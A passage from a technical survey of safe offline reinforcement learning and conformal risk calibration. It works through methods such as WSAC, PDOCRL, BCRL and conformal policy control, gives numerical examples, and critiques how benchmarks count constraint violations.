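The conjecture is that this theorem extends to constrained learning, but there is a reason to doubt it. In constrained learning, the second player only chooses the multiplier $\lambda$. Once a policy's reward $J_r$ and cost $J_c$ are known from the data, its payoff $J_r-\lambda J_c$ is known for every $\lambda$. The counterexample requires a row with one entry known and the other missing, and that can't happen here.

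Later work showed that the conjecture does not hold in general. In *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) prove a guarantee for a primal-dual algorithm, PDOCRL, when the data cover only an optimal policy. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) had already proved one for linear models under partial coverage.

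PDOCRL avoids the problem by never directly estimating the cost of the actor's current policy. Instead, it keeps a separate set of importance weights and adjusts the penalty on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) using the weighted average of the recorded costs. The weights have a fixed upper bound, so this average is reliable even in rounds when the actor's policy differs greatly from the behavior in the data. An adversarial value function pushes the weights and the policy to be consistent with each other.

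The assumptions are still strong. Engineers must know a bound on the largest importance weight of the optimal policy. The function class must contain the Q-function of every candidate policy, along with certain combinations of the reward and constraint functions. At least one policy must also meet the limits with a margin (Slater's condition). In return, the learned policy is guaranteed to exceed the limits by no more than an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. WSAC's guarantee works with any covered reference policy, but it is relative to that policy rather than to the limits.

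Ko and colleagues agree with the narrower criticism. When the dataset has only partial coverage, an actor-critic method cannot reliably update the weight on its safety constraint from the estimated cost of each policy it tries.

### WSAC's results

Wei and colleagues tested WSAC in four simulated environments. In BallCircle and CarCircle, the agent earns reward for circling quickly and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe zone. In PointButton it has to reach and press the right button, and in PointPush it has to push a box to a goal, in both cases avoiding hazards. They divided each policy's cost by the limit, so a cost of up to 1 counts as safe. These are the rewards and costs for four of the seven methods:

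| Environment | Imitation: reward, cost | Imitation of safe episodes: reward, cost | CPQ: reward, cost | WSAC: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.70, 0.95 | 0.61, 0.49 | 0.62, 0.76 | 0.75, 0.27 |
| CarCircle | 0.57, 1.43 | 0.57, 0.65 | 0.67, 0.28 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| PointButton | 0.26, 1.75 | 0.12, 0.69 | 0.43, 3.10 | 0.13, 0.67 |
| PointPush | 0.13, 0.67 | 0.20, 1.35 | −0.01, 2.39 | 0.07, 0.52 |
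| Average | 0.42, 1.20 | 0.38, 0.80 | 0.36, 1.63 | 0.41, 0.51 |

CPQ is an older method that adds cost penalties to Q-learning. WSAC was the only one of the seven methods to stay within the limit in all four environments. In three of them it also earned the highest reward of any safe method, but by only 0.01 or 0.02, with three random seeds. In the fourth, PointPush, imitating the whole dataset was also safe and earned nearly twice as much.

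The limit was a total cost of 40 per episode, so WSAC's average of 0.51 means a cost of about 20 per episode. That counts as safe under this definition, but it would be a lot of collisions for a real robot.

A second comparison averages over three cost limits, using published results for the other methods. WSAC falls short of the best of them in at least two environments, although Wei and colleagues conclude that it matches or beats the best in every one. In CarCircle, CPQ earned a reward of 0.71 at a cost of 0.33, while WSAC earned 0.65 at a cost of 0.55. In PointPush, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model that takes a target reward and cost as inputs, earned 0.21 at a cost of 0.65, while WSAC earned 0.07 at a cost of 0.61.

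The tested program also differs from the algorithm in the theorems. It uses a squared Bellman error, which brings back the bias described in the previous section. It raises $\lambda$ during training from 1 to at most 20. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda=20$ gives a slack of 5 in Theorem 5.2, far more than the largest possible average cost. It also adds a fixed amount to the estimated cost when updating the actor. The program's good safety record may be due more to these choices than to the theory.

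An ablation in the small simulated problem suggests that the weighted Bellman term matters more than the one-sided penalty. The full algorithm had an average cost of 0.014 and an average reward of 0.788. Removing the weighted Bellman term raised the cost to 0.323, above the limit of 0.1, and lowered the reward to 0.684. Removing the one-sided penalty changed neither average, although Wei and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning the algorithm for higher rewards.

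### How the benchmark counts violations

Most papers in this field, including Wei and colleagues', use the public collection DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning). *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 38 tasks in DSRL and tests each method under three cost limits, with three random seeds and 20 episodes per policy.

The scoring may make a method look safer than it is. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) points out that the criterion applies to the average cost of an episode and doesn't require safety in every state.

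Papers also often average a method's scores over the three limits before deciding whether it is safe. Suppose a policy has a cost of 12 per episode whatever limit it is given. Dividing that cost by limits of 10, 20 and 40 gives scores of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.7, which is below 1, so the method counts as safe even though it breaks the strictest limit.

*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that training constrains the discounted cost, while the benchmark adds up undiscounted costs. The usual correction converts the benchmark's limit to a discounted one by assuming that the cost is the same at every step. For a 300-step episode with $\gamma=0.99$, this turns a limit of 20 into about 6.3. But if all the costs come in the last 100 steps, a policy can have more than 70 costly steps and still meet the converted limit.

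An agent can also have a low cost without doing its task. Ko and colleagues compared PDOCRL with seven other methods on eight tasks, and only PDOCRL stayed below the cost limit on average in every task. Its average cost and average reward were both 0.30, while imitating safe episodes gave a reward of 0.52 and a cost of 0.82. On the two tasks with a four-legged robot, PDOCRL had a cost of zero and a reward of 0.03 or less. In BallCircle and CarCircle, it was more cautious than WSAC, with costs of 0.21 and 0.11 and slightly to moderately lower rewards.

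### Newer ways to handle limited coverage

Recent methods differ mainly in how they keep the policy close to the data. The simplest approach is to penalise distance from the behaviour policy. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) includes this penalty in its objective, but addresses the harder case where the dataset contains no unsafe steps. Every cost in such a dataset is zero, so a cost critic can't learn from it alone what is unsafe. The learner therefore also uses a description of the constraint.

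BCRL, the method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026), removes unsafe actions before the actor chooses one. It first learns $Q_c^*(s,a)$, the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. While the robot runs, it tracks a remaining budget $b$ and considers only actions with $Q_c^*(s,a)\le b$. If the budget is 3 and going right leads to a future cost of at least 5, going right is excluded. The actor can then maximise reward among the remaining actions without penalising cost.

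Subtracting each cost from the budget works if the environment is deterministic. If outcomes are random, it can leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state where the lowest possible future cost is 0 or to one where it is 4. The action's expected cost is 2, so a budget of 2 permits it. But if the robot ends up in the worse state, every action exceeds the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a different update for random environments.

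To avoid guessing the values of untried actions, BCRL estimates values only for actions that appear in the data. This rule alone doesn't address actions that appear only a few times, such as the robot's four clean passes on the right. Brahmanage and Kumar report that BCRL matches or outperforms earlier methods on DSRL tasks and on a navigation task based on historical ship movements in the Singapore Strait.

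Another option is to filter the data before training. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) select trajectories that look safe and train a policy to imitate them. A model learns to score trajectories from pairs of short clips, labelled only by which clip is safer. The method then chooses a cut-off score using 200 random trajectories, each labelled by whether it exceeded its cost budget. This method belongs to the same family as conformal risk control, but its guarantee holds with high probability instead of on average. With the main settings, the method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of trajectories are unsafe.

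The strictest cut-off keeps the top 15% of trajectories, which would include about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. For a large dataset, the method can certify this selection only if at most 4 of the 30 are unsafe. If 5 are unsafe, the method returns a cautious selection without a certificate, because a selection that is just over 25% unsafe would still show 5 or fewer unsafe trajectories among the 30 about 20% of the time.

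Haroon and Fleming tested this on 15 DSRL tasks with fairly strict budgets of 20 or 25 per episode. They trained the other methods themselves and didn't include WSAC.

| Method | Tasks with average cost within budget |
|---|---|
| Certified safety curation | 12 of 15 |
| Imitation of all trajectories within budget | 12 of 15 |
| CDT | 5 of 15 |
| CPQ | 4 of 15 |
| COptiDICE, which reweights the data | 2 of 15 |
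| Imitation of the whole dataset | 2 of 15 |

CDT's count rose to 7 when it used its safest cost target for each task. The three more elaborate methods had a cost label for every step, yet did much worse than imitation of well-chosen data. However, some of the safe policies earned little reward. On one button-pressing task, the policy trained on well-chosen data averaged a reward of $-0.10$, compared with 7.45 for imitation of the whole dataset.

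The certificate was available for only four of the 15 tasks, and it describes the training data rather than the policy. On a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. On two other tasks, policies exceeded the budget even when they were trained to imitate only trajectories within it. Haroon and Fleming found that selection also helped other learners. When they retrained CDT on the selections for the four certified tasks, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs.

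They also checked individual episodes, which the benchmark's averages don't show. Pooling the 15 tasks, they calculated an upper bound on the chance that an episode goes over budget. It was 22.4% for the curated policies, 24.3% for imitation of only the trajectories within budget, and 62.7% for imitation of the whole dataset.

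## Do old data still bound the risk once the policy changes?

Haroon and Fleming's certificate describes the selected training data, and some policies trained on such data still went over budget. Similarly, conformal margins apply only to the policy that produced the calibration data.

Fresh calibration data would solve the problem, but collecting them means running the new policy before anyone knows whether it is safe. Using the old data avoids this danger, but choosing the new policy with those data favours policies whose risk they underestimate by chance.

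In this section, a constraint violation is a decision with an unsafe or unusable outcome. The decision may be a single action or a plan for a whole episode.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Suppose the robot's old policy spent 10% of its steps beside the obstacle, and the new policy will spend 50% there. Of the 100 calibration steps, all from the old policy, 90 are on open floor and 10 are beside the obstacle. Those 10 have the largest forecast errors. For a target error rate of 5%, split conformal prediction uses the 96th smallest error, which is the sixth smallest of the 10. A new error beside the obstacle exceeds it with probability 5/11, so under the new policy the prediction set misses on about 23% of steps.

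Weighted conformal prediction corrects this with importance weights. Each open-floor score gets a weight of $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$, and each score from beside the obstacle gets $0.5/0.1=5$. The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 95% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new observation, whose score counts as infinite because its error is still unknown.

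For a new step beside the obstacle, the total is $50+50+5=105$. The infinite score and the largest recorded error each make up 4.8% of it. Excluding both would omit 9.5%, so the threshold has to be the largest recorded error. A new error beside the obstacle exceeds this threshold with probability 1/11, so about 4.5% of all steps are misses.

The proof resembles the one for ordinary conformal prediction, where the new score is equally likely to be any of the scores if we know their values but not their order. In this case, the probability that it is a particular score is proportional to that observation's weight. The proof requires exact weights, a new policy that the engineers fixed before looking at the calibration data, and an old policy that had some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

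### How the weights multiply

The example assumed that the new policy will spend half its time beside the obstacle. Engineers rarely know this, because it depends on how the environment responds, but they may know how likely each policy is to choose each action. If they weight whole trajectories, the environment's unknown probabilities cancel. Each trajectory's weight is then the product, over all its steps, of the new policy's probability of choosing the action taken divided by the old policy's.

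Suppose the old policy takes a certain action with probability 5/6 at every step, and the new policy always takes it. The ratio of new to old probability is 1.2 per step, so the weight over 50 steps is $1.2^{50}\approx9{,}100$. Only about one old trajectory in 9,100 takes that action throughout, and all the others have a weight of zero. A finite prediction set at a 5% error rate needs at least 19 usable scores, so the engineers would need about 173,000 recorded trajectories.

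Multiplying weights across steps is the main obstacle to conformal off-policy evaluation, which uses one policy's data to put an interval around another policy's return (the discounted total of rewards in one run). The marginalised weights of the actor-critic methods avoid this multiplication, but they describe an average over steps rather than the outcome of a whole run.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shortens the part of the trajectory that needs correcting. The method trains a model to predict the distribution of returns from each state. For each calibration state, it adds up the next $k$ recorded rewards and samples the rest of the return from the model. The conformal score is the gap between this partly simulated return and the model's average prediction. With $k=5$, a ratio of 1.2 per step multiplies to only about 2.5 over the recorded steps.

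The substitution also handles returns that no log records in full. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards after step 50 carry about 60% of the total discount weight, so a 50-step log misses most of the return. A larger $k$ relies more on recorded rewards and less on the model.

Gan and colleagues draw their calibration observations at random from the log to limit the dependence between neighbouring steps, favouring observations that resemble what the new policy would encounter. In simulated tests, including one in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, their intervals had better coverage than intervals taken directly from a learned return distribution. But the guarantee is asymptotic, and it weakens with errors in the model and the estimated weights. If the model never learned about a rare crash, the simulated part of the return won't include one.

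The method evaluates a policy chosen in advance. If an engineer computed such intervals for many policies and deployed the one that looked safest, the choice would again tend to favor policies whose risk had been underestimated.

### Clipping the new policy

Prinster and colleagues make the choice of policy part of the calibration. Their method, conformal policy control, starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose risk is at most a chosen limit $\alpha$, and a new policy $\pi$ that any training method may have produced. It blends the two by limiting how much more often the agent may take an action than the safe policy does:

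$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the situation, and $\beta$ is the clip (earlier sections used $\beta$ for the weight on the Bellman error). After clipping, the probabilities must be rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose a robot can take a slow route, with a 2% risk of a violation, or a fast route, with a 30% risk. The safe policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the new policy with 0.2 and 0.8. A clip of 0.8 leaves the slow route at 0.2 but lowers the fast route from 0.8 to $0.8\times0.1=0.08$. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.714 and 0.286, so the risk is $0.714\times0.02+0.286\times0.30=0.10$.

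| Clip $\beta$ | Chance of the slow route | Chance of the fast route | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 or less (the safe policy) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.076 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| 8 or more (the new policy) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.244 |

If the engineers knew these risks and had a limit of 0.10, they would choose a clip of 0.8. In practice they have only the safe policy's log. For each clip, the algorithm reweights the recorded losses $l_i$ to represent the blended policy, and requires

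$$\sum_i \tilde w_i\,l_i+\tilde w_{\max}B\ \le\ \alpha.$$

The $\tilde w_i$ are the weights after rescaling, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\tilde w_{\max}$ is the largest weight the next observation could have. The algorithm starts with the safe policy, raises the clip step by step, and stops just before the first failure.

Suppose the log contains 90 slow trips with 2 violations and 10 fast trips with 3. At a clip of 0.8, each slow trip has a weight of 0.79 and each fast trip has a weight of 2.86. The left-hand side is then 0.127, which is too high. The largest clip that passes is about 0.54, where the true risk is 0.079. With ten times as many trips in the same proportions, the largest passing clip would be about 0.74.

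The agent runs the blended policy by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability $\min(1,\beta\pi_0/\pi)$, and draws again if it rejects the action. At a clip of 0.8, it accepts every proposal of the slow route and one in ten of the fast route. This gives exactly the probabilities in the table without retraining. It also works when there are too many possible actions to list, as with the outputs of a language model.

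For actions that the safe policy never takes, clipping acts much like a pessimistic critic. It sets their probability to zero, however likely they are under the new policy.

### Why the search starts from the safe end

Standard conformal risk control can look for the least cautious setting that passes, because more caution never increases the loss. Loosening a clip, however, can raise the risk and then lower it. For example, suppose three actions have risks of 5%, 40% and 0%. The safe policy takes them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the new one with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The risk is 0.08 under the safe policy, 0.17 at a clip of 2, and 0.085 under the new policy. With a limit of 0.10, a search from the safe end stops at a clip of 0.25, even though the unclipped new policy also meets the limit.

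This caution keeps the algorithm from jumping to an aggressive setting that passes by luck, but it doesn't guarantee the limit. Prinster and colleagues show why in the more general problem where a setting changes the losses directly. Suppose the limit is 0.10, the largest loss is 0.15, and the three observations have these losses:

| Observation | Setting 1 (least cautious) | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 (safest) |
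|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.075 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Two of the observations A, B and C are calibration data, and the third is new. If A is new, the rule picks setting 1, where A has its highest loss. If B is new, it picks setting 2, and if C is new, it picks setting 3. The loss on the new observation is 0.15 each time, 50% above the limit, because the chosen setting depends so heavily on which observation is missing from the calibration data.

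The theorem for this general problem therefore includes a stability term, $K\varepsilon$, and bounds the expected loss by $\alpha+K\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average change in the chosen setting when one observation replaces another, and $K$ is the fastest rate at which a loss can change with the setting. Engineers usually can't check $K$ for losses that the environment determines.

Clipping removes this difficulty, since raising the clip by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most 1%. The smoothness belongs to the policy, which the engineers know. Theorem 4.6 then states that the expected loss under the chosen policy is at most

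$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ now bounds the average relative change in the clip.

With $\alpha=0.10$, $B=1$ and an average change of 5%, the bound is 0.145. Whether 5% is realistic depends on the data. In the log of 100 trips, if one of the three violations on the fast route had been a clean trip, the permitted clip would have been 0.82 instead of 0.54. The true risk would then have been just over the limit. Most single replacements matter far less, but with only ten fast trips the choice of clip isn't very stable.

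Prinster and colleagues' claim that their method provably enforces the user's risk tolerance is therefore too strong unless $\varepsilon$ is zero or the engineers lower the target to allow for $\varepsilon$. The theorem also assumes that the safe policy's own log always passes the check. If the log fails, the algorithm falls back on the safe policy, which is sensible, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

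The program also approximates the weights, while the theorem covers only exact ones. After several rounds of updates, the log comes from several policies, each of which depended on earlier data. Computing the exact weights then requires a sum over every order in which the observations could have occurred, and 20 observations have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders. The program instead treats all past policies as one mixture and uses the largest weight in a sample to estimate the largest possible weight. That estimate can be too low if a rare action has a very high weight.

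### What the experiments tested

Prinster and colleagues report two main experiments on policy control and a third on medical question answering. In the third, GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered medical questions, and a second model had split the answers into separate claims. The method sets a confidence threshold for keeping a claim, to limit the share of kept claims that are false. This share is the loss, and it isn't monotone in the threshold. If an answer has three true claims and one false one, 25% of its claims are false, and dropping a true claim raises that to 33%.

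Across 25 random splits of the data, the method held the average share of false claims at or below every target. It also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often far more. The experiment tests the extension of risk control to non-monotonic losses, but it does not test a change of policy, because the same model wrote the answers throughout.

The second experiment, on active learning, does involve a change of policy. A learner chooses which records from a pool to add to its training data, and prefers those about which its predictions are least certain. The researchers defined some records as off limits, and made the uncertain ones more likely to be forbidden. On three datasets (simulated robot-arm movements, aircraft-wing noise and healthcare use), conformal policy control held the violation rate at the target of $\alpha=0.2$ while prediction error fell. In some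 cases the error was lower than without the control.

In the third experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles protein design. After each round, the researchers fine-tuned the model on scored examples. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon passed 80%. Conformal policy control kept that share near the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, the search also found slightly better sequences than it did without control, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. A 60% limit would be far too high for collisions, but an infeasible sequence wastes only one evaluation.

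A supplementary test compared the method with a standard optimiser that learns a model of its constraint. The target violation rate was 0.4, and the standard optimiser exceeded it at all three sampling temperatures. The conformal version stayed well below the target and found solutions that were about as good or better.

None of these is a long control task. A forbidden record or an infeasible sequence doesn't leave the agent in a more dangerous state for its next decision, as a bad turn does for a robot. One could treat a whole 50-step episode as a single action, but then the ratios multiply again. Even with 1,000 recorded episodes, a limit of 0.10 and no violations, the check allows no episode to become more than about 111 times as likely as before, and the new policy in the earlier example would need a factor of 9,100.

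### Recalibrating after every update

Reweighting works only if the outcome of a given decision has the same distribution under both policies. This condition can fail for forecasts of a pedestrian's path because the pedestrian may react to the car's plan, as in crowd navigation. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) handle this by changing the plan gradually and collecting new data each time.

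The car starts with a very cautious plan that keeps it outside a wide tube around the pedestrian's predicted path. It follows this plan many times, and conformal prediction on the recorded paths gives a radius $q$ that would have been enough. A narrower tube leads to a different plan, and the pedestrian may react differently to that plan, so the method adds an allowance to $q$ for the largest possible reaction.

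The allowance depends on the new plan, which in turn depends on the new radius. To break the circle, let $\kappa$ be the greatest distance by which the pedestrian's path can shift for each metre of change in the radius. If the old radius $r$ was larger than $q$, the new radius $r'$ has to satisfy $r'=q+\kappa(r-r')$, so

$$r'=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

With $r=2$ m, $q=0.8$ m and $\kappa=0.25$, the new radius is 1.04 m. The 24 cm added to $q$ covers the pedestrian's reaction to a tube whose radius is 96 cm smaller.

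If the bound on the reaction is correct and the planner can find a plan that avoids the tube, the next plan is safe for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee holds with confidence $1-\delta$ over the calibration data and, unlike the theorem for conformal policy control, has no stability term. But the confidence applies to each update separately, so with $\delta=0.05$, the union bound guarantees a combined confidence of only 5% after 19 updates.

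The guarantee requires engineers to know how strongly the pedestrian can react. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a bound from limits on how fast the motions of car and pedestrian can diverge, and these limits can compound over time. If a difference in position can grow by 5% per step, it can grow more than elevenfold in 50 steps. Engineers can instead estimate this sensitivity from data, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate.

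In the car simulation, the robust rule kept both tube coverage and the share of safe episodes at the 90% target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. When the researchers recalibrated without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered only after the plan stopped changing. Calibrating once with a non-reacting pedestrian also led to coverage near zero.

A second simulation, with one drone flying among five others, is less informative. The radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m and the drone made better progress, but all four rules in the comparison were safe in every test episode, and the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The study used the largest of the five drones' separate 90% radii as a joint radius. By the union bound, this guarantees only 50% coverage for all five at once, although the measured coverage stayed above 90%. The study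 set $\kappa$ to 0.6, but the convergence theorem requires a value below 1/3, so it does not guarantee the convergence observed in the simulation.

Neither study trained a policy by reinforcement learning during the updates. Each changed only the radius, which a planner or safety filter used to determine the actions. A learning algorithm can change a policy in thousands of ways at once, and a small change in the training data may change the policy's actions abruptly. The smoothness assumption would be much harder to justify for such an algorithm.

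### Testing the finished policy

Another option is to leave training unchanged and decide afterwards whether to use the trained policy. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) treat each trained policy as one observation. They trained about 500 calibration policies with different settings and random seeds, ran each in a simulator under a specified mix of normal and difficult conditions, and labelled a policy unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of scenarios.

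A neural network predicts a policy's risk $\hat p$ from a smaller set of simulations, mostly of conditions near the border between success and failure. The calibration score is $1-\hat p$ for an unsafe policy and 0 for a safe one. With $\alpha=0.10$ and 500 policies, the threshold $\hat q$ is the 451st smallest score. The system deploys a new policy if $\hat p+\hat q\le0.05$ and rejects it if $\hat p>0.05$. Otherwise, it abstains and keeps using a conventional controller.

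The theorem limits to 10% the probability that a policy is both unsafe and deployed. This is weaker than a 10% limit on the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. If the system deployed only 20% of policies, half of those could be unsafe without exceeding the theorem's limit.

The scoring rule also means that calibration mainly determines whether the system can deploy any policy at all, rather than setting a margin for each policy. The system can deploy a policy only if $\hat q$ is at most 0.05, which requires at least 451 of the 500 scores to be that low. An unsafe policy scores that low only if the network put its risk at 95% or more. If the network gave 50 or more unsafe policies a risk estimate below 95%, the system never deploys anything. Otherwise, it relies almost entirely on the network's own 5% cut-off.

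Jang and colleagues tested the system on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the policies it deployed were unsafe, and it reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies. For the best competing test, these figures were 8.6% and 79.8%. When operating conditions differed by 30% from the specification, the unsafe share rose to 19.4%, but regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%.

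The guarantee requires the new policy to be exchangeable with the calibration policies. An engineer who trains 20 policies and submits only the best one breaks that assumption, and Jang and colleagues list such selection as a possible violation. The system also avoids the problem of old data only by running every new policy in a simulator. Without an accurate simulator, engineers must either reweight logs or try the policy on the real machine.

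### Calibrating a pessimistic policy

Engineers could combine pessimism with conformal calibration by training a pessimistic policy on one part of an offline dataset and using the rest to decide how far to trust that policy. Conformal policy control allows this in principle because it makes no assumptions about how the new policy was trained. The test by Jang and colleagues could also be applied to such a policy, though they don't name a pessimistic offline method among the learners they study.

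Calibration would relate a method's settings directly to a failure rate. Prinster and colleagues point out that the strength of a conservative penalty, including the one in CQL, has no such direct relation. An engineer can't turn "at most 2% violations" into a penalty weight without trying several weights and measuring the results. In a sequence-design experiment that comes close to testing this, Prinster and colleagues fine-tuned the model with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs and discourages large departures from a reference model. This serves a similar purpose to pessimism about values, though it is a different method, and the share of infeasible sequences still passed 80%.

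In return, pessimism should make calibration easier, because a policy that stays close to the data has smaller importance weights. In the example with two routes, if a pessimistic learner takes the fast route 40% of the time instead of 80%, its largest weight before clipping falls from 8 to 4. At a risk limit of 0.10, rejection sampling then accepts 84% of its proposals instead of 28%, although the final policy is the same in this simple case. With many actions, smaller weights would also leave more of the log usable for estimating the risk.

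Haroon and Fleming also combined calibration with offline learning, but they calibrated before there was a policy to check. Calibrating the policy itself raises difficulties that their method avoids. If a person collected the data, the exact probability of each recorded action is unknown, so the weights have to be estimated and the guarantee no longer holds exactly. The safe policy also has to meet the limit itself, whereas WSAC's guarantee is relative to its reference policy. Because the earlier operator exceeded the limit on contact, conformal policy control has no safe policy to start from in that case.

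## What do the two approaches cost in computation and data?

Conformal calibration needs far less data than offline learning because it only measures the errors of one existing predictor. Offline learning has to find a good policy among a huge number of candidates, so its estimates must be accurate for all of them at once. A finite conformal set at a 5% error rate requires at least 19 scores, while A-Crab's theorem can easily require 100 million recorded steps.

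A set built from 19 scores may be far too wide for the robot to act on, and narrowing it takes a better predictor, which needs data of its own, so conformal prediction isn't five million times more efficient. Calibration's accuracy, however, doesn't depend on the length of the task or the size of the model. With 1,000 independent scores, coverage varies between calibration sets by about 0.7 percentage points, whether the predictor is a straight line or a large neural network.

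The two approaches also do their work at different times. The robot in Zhou and colleagues' simulations has to plan and test each action while it runs, whereas an offline learner does nearly all its work before deployment.

### Modelling the robot's motion

Conformal prediction adds almost no computation. At each step, the controller only inserts one new score into a sorted list and reads off an entry. Most of the computation goes to the drift model and the planner.

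A Gaussian process predicts the drift at a new point from that point's similarity to every point recorded so far. To fit one exactly, a computer has to factorise an $N\times N$ table of similarities between all pairs of data points, which takes a number of operations proportional to $N^3$. Ten episodes of 300 steps give 3,000 data points, and $3{,}000^3$ is 27 billion. Fifty episodes give 15,000 points, and the figure rises 125-fold to about 3.4 trillion. The table then has 225 million entries, which take up 1.8 GB at 8 bytes each. (Extending an existing factorisation is cheaper, at about $N^2$ operations per new point, but this also grows as the robot learns.)

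Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by approximating the Gaussian process with a weighted sum of $P=200$ fixed waves, or Fourier features. The drift becomes $W\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the values of the 200 waves at a given state and action, and $W$ holds the weights. The robot learns the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. This requires only a $200\times200$ table, which doesn't grow with more data. Each new step updates the table with about $P^2=40{,}000$ operations, and inverting it takes about $P^3=8$ million. An episode of 300 steps with one inversion therefore takes roughly 20 million operations, however long the robot has been running.

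The features also let Thompson sampling run with little computation. The program samples a drift model by drawing one set of weights at the start of the episode (400 numbers for the robot, whose state has two coordinates) and uses it for all 300 steps. With an exact Gaussian process, the program would have to sample a whole function and keep its values at thousands of points consistent with each other.

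The approximation works because the usual similarity function is an average of waves over many frequencies. Random Fourier features sample those frequencies at random. For similarities between 0 and 1, the typical error with $P$ features is up to about $1/\sqrt P$, or 0.07 with 200 features, and halving the error takes four times as many features. Quadrature Fourier features choose the frequencies by a numerical integration rule, which is much more accurate for smooth functions of a few inputs.

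Quadrature takes too much computation when there are many inputs. The standard rule places frequencies on a grid and uses two features, a sine and a cosine, for each one. With 10 frequencies per input, a model needs $2\times10^2=200$ features for two inputs, 20,000 for four and 2 million for six. The mobile robot has four inputs, two for its position and two for its commanded velocity, so a grid of 200 features has only about three frequencies per input. Using 10 per input would mean inverting a $20{,}000\times20{,}000$ matrix, which takes about 8 trillion operations, more than the exact Gaussian process needed for all 15,000 data points.

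A robot arm with seven joints has 21 inputs (a position, speed and torque for each joint), so a grid with only two frequencies per input would require over 4 million features. Engineers can avoid this growth if the drift is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few inputs, because each term then needs only a small grid. Random features don't need a grid, but their accuracy improves slowly.

Zhou and colleagues timed training with all three drift models on the mobile robot task, using an Intel i9 processor and an RTX A5000 graphics card. They found that the Gaussian process did not scale as training episodes accumulated, while both kinds of Fourier features did.

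The Gaussian process was slower, but on the pendulum it needed the fewest episodes to match the reward of a controller that knew the true dynamics, followed by the quadrature features and then the random features. However, Zhou and colleagues also describe its reward as worse than that of either approximation. It kept the pendulum much further from its safety limit than they did. So for a small system that will run for only a few episodes, the slower model may still be the better choice.

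### What the regret bound says

Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical bound on how much performance the robot loses while it learns. Its planner minimises a running cost, made up of the squared distance to the goal and the squared speed. (This cost measures poor performance, not harm.) Regret is the total running cost over all training episodes, minus the expected total for the best policy. For $T$ episodes of $K$ steps, $P$ features and a state with $n$ coordinates, the bound on expected regret is

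$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\widetilde O\left(\sqrt{P(P+n+K)K^3T}\right),$$

where $\widetilde O$ hides constants and logarithms.

With $P=200$, $n=2$, $K=300$ and $T=50$, the square root is about 12 million. The robot takes 15,000 steps during training, so this would allow a regret of nearly 800 per step. A robot that stood still 3 m from its goal throughout would incur a cost of only 9 per step.

The looseness is easier to measure on the pendulum because the simulation limits its speed and torque. If the angle stays between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, no policy can incur a cost above about 35.5 per step, so the regret over 50 episodes of 150 steps can't exceed about 266,000. With the same number of features, the expression in the bound comes to 3.4 million. It falls below the limit implied by the maximum cost per step only after about 8,400 episodes.

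The bound still shows how total regret scales. It grows with $\sqrt T$, so the bound on average regret per episode halves when the robot trains for four times as many episodes. It also grows with the number of features. For the mobile robot, going from 200 to 20,000 features makes the bound about 64 times larger, and the robot would then need about 4,000 times as many episodes to reach the same average. A richer model therefore needs more data as well as more computation, at least in theory.

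Even the scaling depends on generous assumptions. The proof applies an earlier theorem to the Fourier features and assumes that the true drift is an exact weighted sum of them. The bound also has no term for the progress the robot loses when the conformal margin blocks an action, as in the earlier trace, where the robot has to brake for 18 steps after two misses in a row.

### Planning and testing every action

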